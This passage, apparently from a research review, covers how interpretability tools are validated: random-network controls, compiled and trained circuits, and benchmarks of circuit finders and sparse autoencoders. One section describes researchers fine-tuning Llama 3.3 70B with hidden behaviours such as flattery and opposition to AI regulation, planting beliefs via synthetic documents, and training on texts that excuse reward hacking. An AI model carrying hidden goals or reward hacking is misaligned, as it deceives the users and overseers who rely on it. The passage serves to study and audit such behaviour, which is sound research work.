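Even then, a successful edit may not show how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, published by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, in which the edited direction had two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried information from the first part to the second, changing the answer by a route the model did not otherwise use.

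Knockoffs would probably also select features from a random network. Such a network may well contain a feature that responds to the word "terrible", and the procedure would be right to select it because it carries information about whether a review is negative. Testing whether training produced the feature requires a different control.

### Random networks as negative controls

*Dead salmons*, in the sense used by *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, are explanations that a method produces for a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The paper sets out a test for them. The experimenter scores the explanation of the trained network, then randomises the weights B times and repeats the whole analysis on each random network. The p-value is

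p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The paper applies this to probes on BERT, using 20 random networks and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. In every layer of the trained model, the probe predicted sentiment much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the random networks. The later layers came closer to doing so.

This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a layer has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5% level. Testing 12 layers also raises the multiple-testing problem that produced the false result in the original dead salmon study. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which would require at least 239 random networks.

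Another experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M as it processed their names. The experimenters kept the model's trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at the input, but randomised the later layers 100 times. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the trained layers helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

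Some of this is easy to explain mathematically. Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic descriptions of SAE features score about as well on large random language models as on trained ones, point out that multiplying activations by random weights does not remove their structure. If an activation is a sum of a few features,

x = Dz,

where z says how strongly each feature is present and D holds their directions, then multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

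Wx = (WD)z.

Only the directions of the features in z have changed, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look *more* sparse, and they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

Random networks do not always do so well. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the description scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input. For example, a word like "serendipitous" is rare, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

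The control also helped reveal a difference that averaging the scores over 100 features had hidden. In the random networks, features that responded to many different words tended to get poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

### Harder comparisons

A random network can't do the task, and it differs from the trained one in almost every way. If a tool's finding disappears when the weights are random, the finding depends on training, but it may still be wrong about what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this test a low bar, though the average description score did not pass it.

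A harder comparison keeps more of the trained network. The table lists some options and the explanation each one can help rule out.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What it can help rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random network | The architecture and the input text | The finding reflects only structure in the input |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned representation of single words | The finding was already in the embeddings |
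| Partly trained copy | Whatever the network learned early | The finding appears before the network learns the task |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained network | The analysis finds a pattern for any set of labels |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles | Any other choice of axes would have done as well |

The rotation, for instance, mixes neurons together, which makes it a good test of a claim about particular neurons. But an ordinary linear probe does equally well after the rotation, so the rotation is a poor test of whether the activations contain some information.

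The choice of random network also matters. Heap and colleagues compared two kinds, one with the model's weights from before training and one with random weights matched in size to the trained weights. On several measures, the matched networks were more like the trained model than the untrained ones were. Someone who used only the untrained weights would have overestimated how much the SAE's results owed to training.

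Researchers can also randomise a network step by step. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for attribution methods, which produce heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it on two image classifiers, randomising layers from the output towards the input and comparing each new heatmap with the original. If a method only picks out edges and textures, its heatmaps will stay similar even when all these layers are random. A large change in the heatmaps proves less. One of the classifiers stopped responding to the image once it was fully random, so two methods produced blank heatmaps, which count as completely dissimilar and get a perfect score whether or not the original heatmaps were right.

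*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activations carries information about which answer a cue pointed to, and compares two kinds of control. One is a random direction with the same statistical properties as the activations. The other repeats the entire fitting procedure after shuffling the answer options, which removes the information about the cue but keeps everything else the procedure does. The second control is stricter, and it was the one that separated real effects from artefacts. A random direction can be too easy to beat because it has not been through a search for directions that work.

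To learn how a stage of training changed a model, a researcher needs to know how much two runs of that stage would differ by chance, but a second run is not always available. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) examines a public series of models that includes only one model from a stage called DPO, which trains on people's preferences. The only available comparison was a pair of runs from another stage, and those runs differed in algorithm and recipe as well as by chance. The paper therefore reports the change in the DPO stage but does not claim that it exceeds chance.

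### A proposal for entrapment in neural networks

Testing a tool on random networks can show that it finds things that aren't there, but it doesn't give the tool's error rate on the trained network. Entrapment might give that rate, but the following is a proposal, not an established method.

Suppose a tool searches an SAE's features for those relevant to some task. For each feature, the experimenter generates a fake one that is active equally often and equally strongly, and has similar correlations with the other features, but has no connection to the task. The tool searches the real and fake features together, unlabeled, and the experimenter then applies the formulas of Wen and colleagues.

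This would help with the earlier example, in which a tool reported 100 findings, 15 matching planted items and 85 unexplained. If the experimenter hides one fake for every real candidate, and the tool reports ten fakes as well as the original 100 findings, then about ten of the 100 are probably false, presumably all among the unexplained 85. The FDP of the whole list of 110 would be between about 9% and 18%, a much narrower range than was possible without the fakes.

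The method requires fakes that are definitely false, which are harder to create in a network than in a database of peptides. A random direction in the activations usually overlaps a little with directions that matter, so deleting it may slightly change the output. The experimenter would therefore have to decide in advance how large an effect makes a feature relevant. The problem is worse for tools that search for whole components, such as the attention heads that move information between words. Deleting a fake head that has no connection to the output has no effect, so any tool that uses ablation will reject it. The estimated error rate will then be zero however many mistakes the tool makes with real heads. But if the experimenter connects the fake head to the output, it becomes part of the network and may no longer be false.

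The equal-chance assumption could also fail in less obvious ways. Fake features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, like Enkhbayar's copies, would almost never be zero, and a tool might reject them for that reason alone. A tool that uses a language model to read examples of each feature could reject the fakes because their examples have nothing in common. In both cases the tool would report too few fakes, and its estimated error rate would be too low.

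Real errors may also tend to resemble the right answer. A tool looking for a feature that represents capital cities might wrongly report one for large cities. A meaningless fake would not reveal that kind of mistake, just as a shuffled peptide does not show how often a close relative is mistaken for the correct peptide. The lower bound would still be valid, so entrapment could show that a tool makes too many errors even when it couldn't show that the tool is reliable.

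False discoveries are also harder to count in short lists. A proteomics program reports thousands of peptides, but a circuit may have only 20 components. If such a list contains, on average, two fakes and two real components that are false discoveries, there is still about a 14% chance that no fakes appear and the estimate is zero. Repeating the search with new fakes would help, as Wen and colleagues did 100 times for their small protein mixture. With knockoffs and q at 10%, the formula requires at least ten findings, so the method could never select a circuit of five components.

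Before relying on the estimate from the fakes, a researcher could check it the way Wen and colleagues checked their formulas with the castor bean. The researcher would run the tool on a network whose mechanism is already known, count its false findings directly and compare the count with the estimate.

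## How can a known mechanism be put into a neural network?

The most certain way to plant a mechanism is to compile a program directly into a network's weights. Other methods use training, which makes the network more realistic but leaves more doubt about what it learned. The doubt is greatest when a developer trains a large language model to behave in a chosen way, because the developer doesn't know how the weights produce that behaviour.

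### Compiling a program into weights

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each symbol in its input, and its layers update these lists in turn. The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers contain *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) layers apply the same calculation to each position separately.

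Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a programming language called RASP whose operations match a transformer's MLP and attention layers. An elementwise operation, such as checking whether each symbol is an "x", corresponds to an MLP. An attention head corresponds to two operations that together move information between positions. *Select* specifies which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values there.

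Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. One of their examples calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". The program has three lines:

1. `is_x = (tokens == "x")` marks each "x" with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0.
2. `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` makes each position look at itself and everything before it.
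3. `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` averages the marks at those positions.

For the input "x a c x", the two variables take these values:

| Variable | x | a | c | x | Component that computes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Head in the second attention layer |

The compiler lists the program's operations and works out every value each variable can take. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, and places these in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on. Finally, it reserves separate dimensions for each variable and writes the weights. The compiled example has 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the symbol, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

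Transformers of this kind start with an attention layer, but the program needs an MLP first, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP writes is_x. In the second attention layer, a head scores every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. At the "c", it gives a weight of one third each to "x", "a" and "c", whose is_x values are 1, 0 and 0, so it writes their average, 1/3. Attention weights are never exactly zero, but the compiler multiplies the scores by 100, which makes the weights on unselected positions negligible. The second MLP does nothing. The true circuit is one MLP and one attention head, and a tool that reports either idle layer as part of it is wrong.

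Compiled weights look unnatural because the compiler keeps variables separate. It reserves dimensions for each variable throughout the network, even if only one layer uses that variable, whereas trained networks seem to reuse dimensions. Each variable also lies along its own axes, so anyone can read it from a few numbers. The MLPs are mostly lookup tables, and each attention head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. The compiled models also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in real transformers.

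A tool may therefore find a compiled mechanism more easily than a learned one, and Lindner and colleagues advise treating success as a minimum requirement. A tool that fails on a compiled network may still work on a trained one, because it might rely on something that only trained networks have. For example, a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate features that share dimensions, but no features share dimensions in these compiled networks.

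Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix to squeeze the activations into fewer dimensions while still producing correct answers and matching the original activations at each layer. The "x"-counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. But when they compressed a program that sorts numbers, the network got almost every answer right while its activations matched the original only partly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). The original stored each number's target position as a category, with one dimension per position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a quantity along a single dimension. Training had changed the mechanism, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly.

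### Compiling a circuit into an existing model

A compiler can also add a circuit to a pretrained language model. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) wrote circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into two such models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, without any training. Sah widened the models' activations and put the circuits in the new dimensions, leaving the old ones in place.

The main difficulty was normalisation, a step that real models have and Tracr leaves out. It multiplies all the activations at a position by a factor that depends on the text and can vary more than 250-fold, so a stored 7 might reach the next layer as 0.7 or 70. Sah solves this by storing a reference value of 1 next to each number. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so later layers can recover the number from their ratio.

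The circuits use less than 0.06% of the weights. On 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits, one model answered 99.17% correctly and the other 100%. The first also reached 100% when the added part ran at higher numerical precision, so rounding probably caused its mistakes. The circuits did not switch on for any of 11,134 inputs unrelated to their task.

Sah wanted accurate arithmetic, not a test for interpretability tools, but this is the closest anyone has come to a spike-in with fully known contents. The circuit would still be easy to find, because it has its own dimensions and no learned feature overlaps with it. The known answer would also cover only the added circuit. The models could presumably already do some arithmetic, so a tool that reported other components might be right.

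### Training a network to follow a program

Weiss and colleagues had already tried training a network to imitate a program. For each symbol in a text, their program counts how many different symbols occur the same number of times as that one. They trained a small transformer both to give the right answers and to match the program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. But attention patterns show only which positions each head attends to, not what information it moves or whether later layers use it.

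Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a stricter method called *interchange intervention training* (IIT). The experimenter writes a program for the task and decides which component of the network should hold each of the program's variables. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the program on the base input, but gives one variable the value it has for the source input. The network undergoes the same swap at the component assigned to that variable. The training loss measures how far the network's output is from the program's:

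loss = sum over pairs of Loss(program's output after the swap, network's output after the swap).

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a tiny network that decides whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, its two hidden units compute

h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The experimenter wants h₁ to hold p and h₂ to hold q, but each unit also contains a little of the other statement. Suppose the base input has both statements true, and the source has p true and q false. Since p is true in both, swapping h₁ should change nothing. But h₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the total falls from 1.05 to 1, and the answer changes to "false".

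Six of the 32 possible swaps go wrong in this way. The share that go right, 81.25% in this case, is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. A single training step raised it to 100%. The small contributions of 0.05 remained but no longer changed any answer. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that the network matches the program exactly. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, each swap has the same effect in the network as in the program. In practice, the loss rarely reaches zero, and there are usually too many pairs to check.

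IIT has a gap, because it never tests the components that the experimenter left out of the circuit. Gupta and colleagues closed this gap with *strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT), which combines three losses:

| Loss | What the experimenter swaps | Output the network must give | What this enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Nothing | The correct answer for the base input | The network can do the task |
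| Interchange | A component assigned to a variable | The program's output after the same swap | The component holds that variable and the network uses it |
| Strictness | A component outside the circuit | The correct answer for the base input | The output does not depend on what that component computes |

Gupta and colleagues explain the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 using only one of its three components. Suppose the first component computes 3x + 2, the second computes x, the third computes −x, and the network adds up all three. The extra terms cancel, so every answer is right, and swapping the first component has exactly the effect IIT requires. But swapping only the second component also changes the answer. A circuit finder would therefore be right to report the second component, but a benchmark with only the first in its answer key would count that as an error. The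 strictness loss penalises the network for having components outside the answer key that affect its output.

When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strictness loss, many components outside the intended circuits affected the output. When they added the loss, such components had little or no effect. They trained each network until it scored 100% on both kinds of swap with inputs it hadn't trained on.

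The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 models, 85 of which implement programs compiled with Tracr. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit found earlier in the language model GPT-2. The circuit works out who received something in an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". This model has six layers with four heads each, and 64 numbers at each position. The strict training also works at larger sizes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes using it to put one program into networks of different shapes, with up to eight heads per layer and 2,048 numbers per position. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still treats InterpBench models as having known computations, alongside language models whose circuits come from published analyses.

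The answer key has a weakness because the strictness loss only rules out components whose contribution varies with the input. Suppose a component outside the circuit always adds 5. Swapping replaces one 5 with another, which changes nothing, but setting the component to zero removes the 5 and may change the answer. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this in one model. Swaps outside the circuit had no measurable effect, but setting components there to zero changed the output 75% of the time for the median component and every time for at least one. They say the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider setting components to zero an unreliable test. Either way, a tool that deletes components could be penalized for reporting one that does matter to the network.

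With SIIT, the experimenter also doesn't know how each component works internally. For example, they know that a particular MLP computes is_x, but not how its weights do so.

### Several circuits in one layer

Each InterpBench model does only one task, so it has few features, and they have little need to share neurons. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on the models. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso therefore used SIIT to train several circuits into one network in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024). They designed four small tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A symbol at the start of each input identifies the task. The circuits use separate attention heads but share MLPs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped this sharing would make individual neurons respond to unrelated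 things, as they do in real models.

Combining tasks complicates the swaps. If an experimenter swaps the information about which task to do, the network may have to check the brackets in a string of letters, and the program has no answer for that. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced symbols that didn't belong to the task with randomly chosen ones that did, which keeps the program running but makes the required output partly arbitrary.

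Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the strictness loss, for which Gupta and colleagues had swapped one unused component at a time. They worried that backup components could hide the effect of a single swap. For example, two unused heads might do the same job, and a later layer might use only the output of the one that hadn't been swapped. They therefore gave each unused component a 50% chance of being swapped at each step, so several were sometimes swapped at once.

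They ran out of time before they could try sparse autoencoders on the networks or check whether the neurons really responded to unrelated things. They also point out that if a sparse autoencoder did not find the expected features, either the autoencoder or the training could be at fault. Microarray researchers had the same problem with the Golden Spike, when they could not tell whether the error estimates or the control was bad.

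### Transferring an algorithm into a language model

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to combine a compiled algorithm with a real language model. They compiled three programs, which add two numbers, count the x's in a string, and check whether each kind of bracket balances. They then trained GPT-2-large to imitate each program, with a loss made of three parts:

- The *task loss* rewards correct answers.
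- The *algorithm loss* is the average over layers of 1 − cos(m, c). Here c is the compiled network's activations and m is the result of passing GPT-2's activations through a linear map, which they trained along with the model. It rewards GPT-2 for encoding the program's variables.
- The *language loss* penalises changes in how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text.

GPT-2 might encode the variables without using them, as can happen with anything a probe finds. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto took the part of the activations that didn't encode the variables and, during training, replaced it with the same part from another example. The model then had to rely on the variables to answer correctly.

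The trained models scored 95.0% on addition, 99.2% on counting and 99.9% on brackets. In the bracket model, noise in the directions that encoded the answer did more damage than noise in random directions, so the model seemed to use those directions. Results were mixed on inputs unlike the training data. The bracket model got 96.6% of nearly balanced strings right, compared with 75.3% for a model trained without the algorithm loss. But replacing every "y" in a string with "z" cut the counting model's accuracy to 4.6%, though it should have made no difference because the model's program counts only x's. The counting model also got only 21.9% of strings made entirely of x's right, though the compiled program solves them all.

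The counting model was therefore not running the program it was supposed to have received. One likely reason is that the algorithm loss compares activations layer by layer and doesn't require each variable to be computed from the earlier ones. Interchange training tests the effects of the variables directly, and Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest using something similar in future. Until then, if a tool's account of how the counting model works differs from the compiled program, the tool's account might well be right.

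### Training in a behaviour

Researchers make most model organisms by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on chosen text. This works on large models and for behaviours that nobody could write as a program. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two training methods to give Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, hidden behaviours such as flattery and opposition to AI regulation.

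One recipe is to train the model on *demonstrations* of a chosen behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had another model play PRISM-4, a fictitious AI with that behaviour, and collected 3,000 conversations in which it showed the behaviour. They added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would otherwise act normally. They trained only on the AI's side of each conversation, so the model learned to write such replies itself.

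The other recipe trains the model on *synthetic documents* that describe the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about imaginary evaluations in which testers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4. After training on these, Llama showed the behaviour when its instructions identified it as PRISM-4.

Developers produce this many documents in stages. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) starts with a description of a fictional world and 11 key facts about it. A language model proposes 75 types of document for each fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 33,000 ideas. It then writes one to ten documents for each idea, briefly planning each one first. The model under study trains on these documents by predicting the next word, just as it first learned from ordinary text.

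*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that making the documents agree with each other and clearly reinforce the main claims matters much more than making them look authentic. Replacing fictional people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made little difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief somewhat.

A planted belief may not have the effects a developer expects. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving in other ways if it later learned to reward hack, but according to the paper, the training did not prevent this.

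### Known behaviour and known mechanism

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their training had worked by testing each model in 50 scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour it was trained to show, with another language model rating the replies. Every model showed its trained behaviour more than the original Llama did. This is good evidence that a model trained to flatter does so, but it doesn't show how the model produces the flattery.

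A model trained to flatter could come to do so in at least two plausible ways. It may have learned the fact that PRISM-4 flatters people, and act this out as it would any other character. Or training may have made it more inclined to praise people in general, without teaching it that fact. Training on documents might favour the first mechanism and training on demonstrations the second, but this is a guess, and a model could do both. If a tool identifies a component as storing facts about PRISM-4, there is no answer key to check that claim against. The experimenter can only check whether the tool helps someone discover that the model flatters.

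Knowing exactly which weights changed doesn't help the experimenter much in identifying the mechanism. Sheshadri and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a compact set of changes added to the original weights, so anyone can list the changes or undo them. But the changes work by altering what the rest of the model does, so the mechanism probably includes parts that the adapter didn't change. Experimenters could try to work out the mechanism by patching activations, but they would then be using interpretability tools to produce the answers needed to test interpretability tools.

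The smaller networks show that a model can perform well while using the wrong mechanism. The counting model, for example, did well on familiar inputs without following its program. Researchers found this only because they had a program to compare the model with, and fine-tuned models usually have none.

The methods also correspond to different controls in other fields. Measuring a neural network means running it and recording its activations. A mechanism in a real model's weights takes part in that run, much as spike-in RNA goes through the same laboratory steps as the sample. Hybrid data would instead correspond to adding known signals to activations already recorded. This could test a sparse autoencoder, but it would not plant a mechanism, because nothing in the network would use the added signals.

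| Method | What is known | How researchers check it | Scale reached | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling a new network (Tracr) | Behaviour, algorithm, location and the purpose of every weight | Correct by construction | Small networks for short programs | Full simulation |
| Compiling into an existing model (Sah) | The same, but only for the added circuit | Correct by construction apart from rounding, plus tests of arithmetic and language | 4 billion parameters | Spike-in |
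| Strict interchange training (SIIT) | Behaviour, algorithm and location, but not how each component works inside | Swapping activations on new inputs | Up to 6 layers and 2,048 numbers per position | Full simulation |
| Transferring a compiled algorithm (Tracr-Injection) | Behaviour on familiar inputs and the directions that encode the variables; the algorithm only in part | Adding noise and testing unfamiliar inputs | GPT-2-large, about 0.8 billion parameters | Spike-in with partly known contents |
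| Fine-tuning on demonstrations or documents | Behaviour, and which weights changed | Prompting the model and rating its replies | 70 billion parameters | Spike-in with unknown contents |

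## What do circuit finders and sparse autoencoders recover when the answer is known?

Gupta and colleagues built the InterpBench networks to test circuit-finding tools against an answer key. The key lists the true *edges*, the connections from one component to a later one that uses its output. Most tools score each edge's importance, and the user chooses a cutoff above which edges count as part of the circuit.

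Suppose a network has 100 edges and 10 of them form the true circuit. At some cutoff, a tool reports 12 edges, 8 of them true. Its recall is 80%, and its false positive rate is 4 out of 90, or 4.4%. Lowering the cutoff tends to raise both. To compare tools without choosing a cutoff, testers use the AUC, which here is how often a true edge scores higher than a false one. When true edges are rare, most of the edges a tool reports can be false even if its AUC is high.

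### Five circuit finders on 16 known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared three kinds of tool, two of them in two versions:

- *ACDC* (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output. It patches each edge in turn and removes the edge if the output barely changes.
- *Subnetwork probing* trains a mask that switches parts of the network off, with a penalty for leaving many parts on. One version masks components and the other masks edges.
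- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) uses gradients to estimate what patching each edge would do, which is much faster than patching them all. A second version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients over several steps, because a single gradient can be wrong about a large change.

They ran these on 16 networks. The table shows how often a randomly chosen ACDC result would have a higher AUC than a randomly chosen result from the method it is compared with.

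| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 54% | 0.03 |

(The last row has the smallest difference but a fairly low p-value. The p-values seem to come from comparing the methods network by network, which can detect a small advantage if it is consistent.)

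ACDC and EAP-IG therefore did about equally well, and plain EAP did badly. Earlier tests had relied largely on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, and had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues show why such circuits are a poor standard for testing circuit finders. They patched GPT-2's components while it worked out who received something, and compared the effects with the published circuit. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the published circuit omits this MLP because the researchers who mapped the circuit had not studied it.

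Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks with planted circuits were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to a score of 100%. This may explain why plain EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. If so, the ranking partly reflects how the experimenters planted the circuits, and the networks lack commutability for these methods.

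### Known and natural circuits side by side

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested circuit finders on four ordinary language models and on one network that they had trained to have a known circuit. The ordinary models have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measured *faithfulness*, which is how much of the model's behaviour survives when they patch everything outside the reported circuit:

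faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is how much higher the model scores one answer than another, and "nothing" means that every component is patched. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 75%. Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and averaged its distance from 100%.

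The table compares the two kinds of score on the task of working out who received something.

| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
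| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of vectors, no patching | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Patching every edge gives the exact effects that EAP only estimates. It was the best method on GPT-2 but the worst on the known circuit, where its AUC of 0.28 means that it usually ranked true edges below false ones. The reason is unclear. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effect of removing one edge at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. But too few examples should push the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it, and EAP shares the second limitation.

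The smaller differences may not be reliable. Random scores should have an AUC of 0.5 on average, but three random runs averaged 0.44, so results on this one network are probably noisy. Plain EAP did about as well here as one version of EAP-IG, although it did badly on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks.

AUC and faithfulness also measure different things. The method that only compares vectors had the same AUC as one version of EAP-IG, but its circuits were much less faithful. Tools also score better on faithfulness when they patch the network the same way the test does. When EAP replaced activations with their average instead of their value from another input, its AUC on the known circuit rose from 0.73 to 0.78, but its circuits on GPT-2 became less faithful, with their distance from perfect faithfulness growing from 0.03 to 0.28. Mueller and colleagues had expected some disadvantage from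 using averages, because their test uses values from another input.

A second part of MIB tests whether methods can locate a single variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is again the share of swaps that have the same effect in the model as in a program containing the variable. For answer position in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, a method that learns directions from the program's behaviour succeeded in 79% of swaps, averaged over layers. Choosing among individual neurons succeeded in 56%, and choosing among SAE features in 48%. Across the tasks, SAE features were generally no better than neurons.

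But nobody planted these variables, so when every method did no better than chance at finding the "carry the one" step in Gemma-2's addition, the methods may have failed, or the model may add numbers some other way.

### Activations made from known features

Because InterpBench networks have so few features, researchers usually test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations that they generate without a network. They choose a set of directions to serve as the true features and make each activation a weighted sum of a few of them. The SAE must recover the directions from the activations alone.

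Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 dictionary entries and set 20 to be active at a time, though nobody would know the right values for these settings in a real model. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary entry was above 0.8.

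They tested four types of SAE. *TopK* keeps the 20 most active entries for each sample. *BatchTopK* keeps 20 on average, so some samples can have more. *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each entry. A *Matryoshka* SAE must also reconstruct the activations from only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general features there.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, a combination of 20 wrong directions can approximate most activations fairly well.

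TopK was the exception and recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success also shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failures came from the tools.

In real models some features are much more common than others. When Korznikov and colleagues varied how often features occurred, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other SAEs 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

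These figures are less bleak when we weight features by how often they are active. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. But someone using an SAE to look for rare behaviour would care about the rarer features. It is also unclear how many of those any method could have found, because the rarest were active only about three times in a million samples.

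### Autoencoders with random parts

A real model has no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they had kept from learning properly. They randomised parts of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model. An SAE has an *encoder*, which sets how active each entry is, and a *decoder*, which holds the entries' directions. One baseline fixed the decoder at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A third let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

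The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma-2 with about 160 active entries. *Probing* is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one entry to recognise a concept; guessing would score 0.5. *Editing* measures whether changing entries can alter one fact about something, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
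|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the entries scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one with directions near their starting points.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The closest baseline differs from column to column, and none matches the trained SAE in every column. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

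The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because every entry could have moved a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within 0.8 of a given real feature, and infer that this SAE could not have learned such features, but their calculation does not rule out this partial alignment. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

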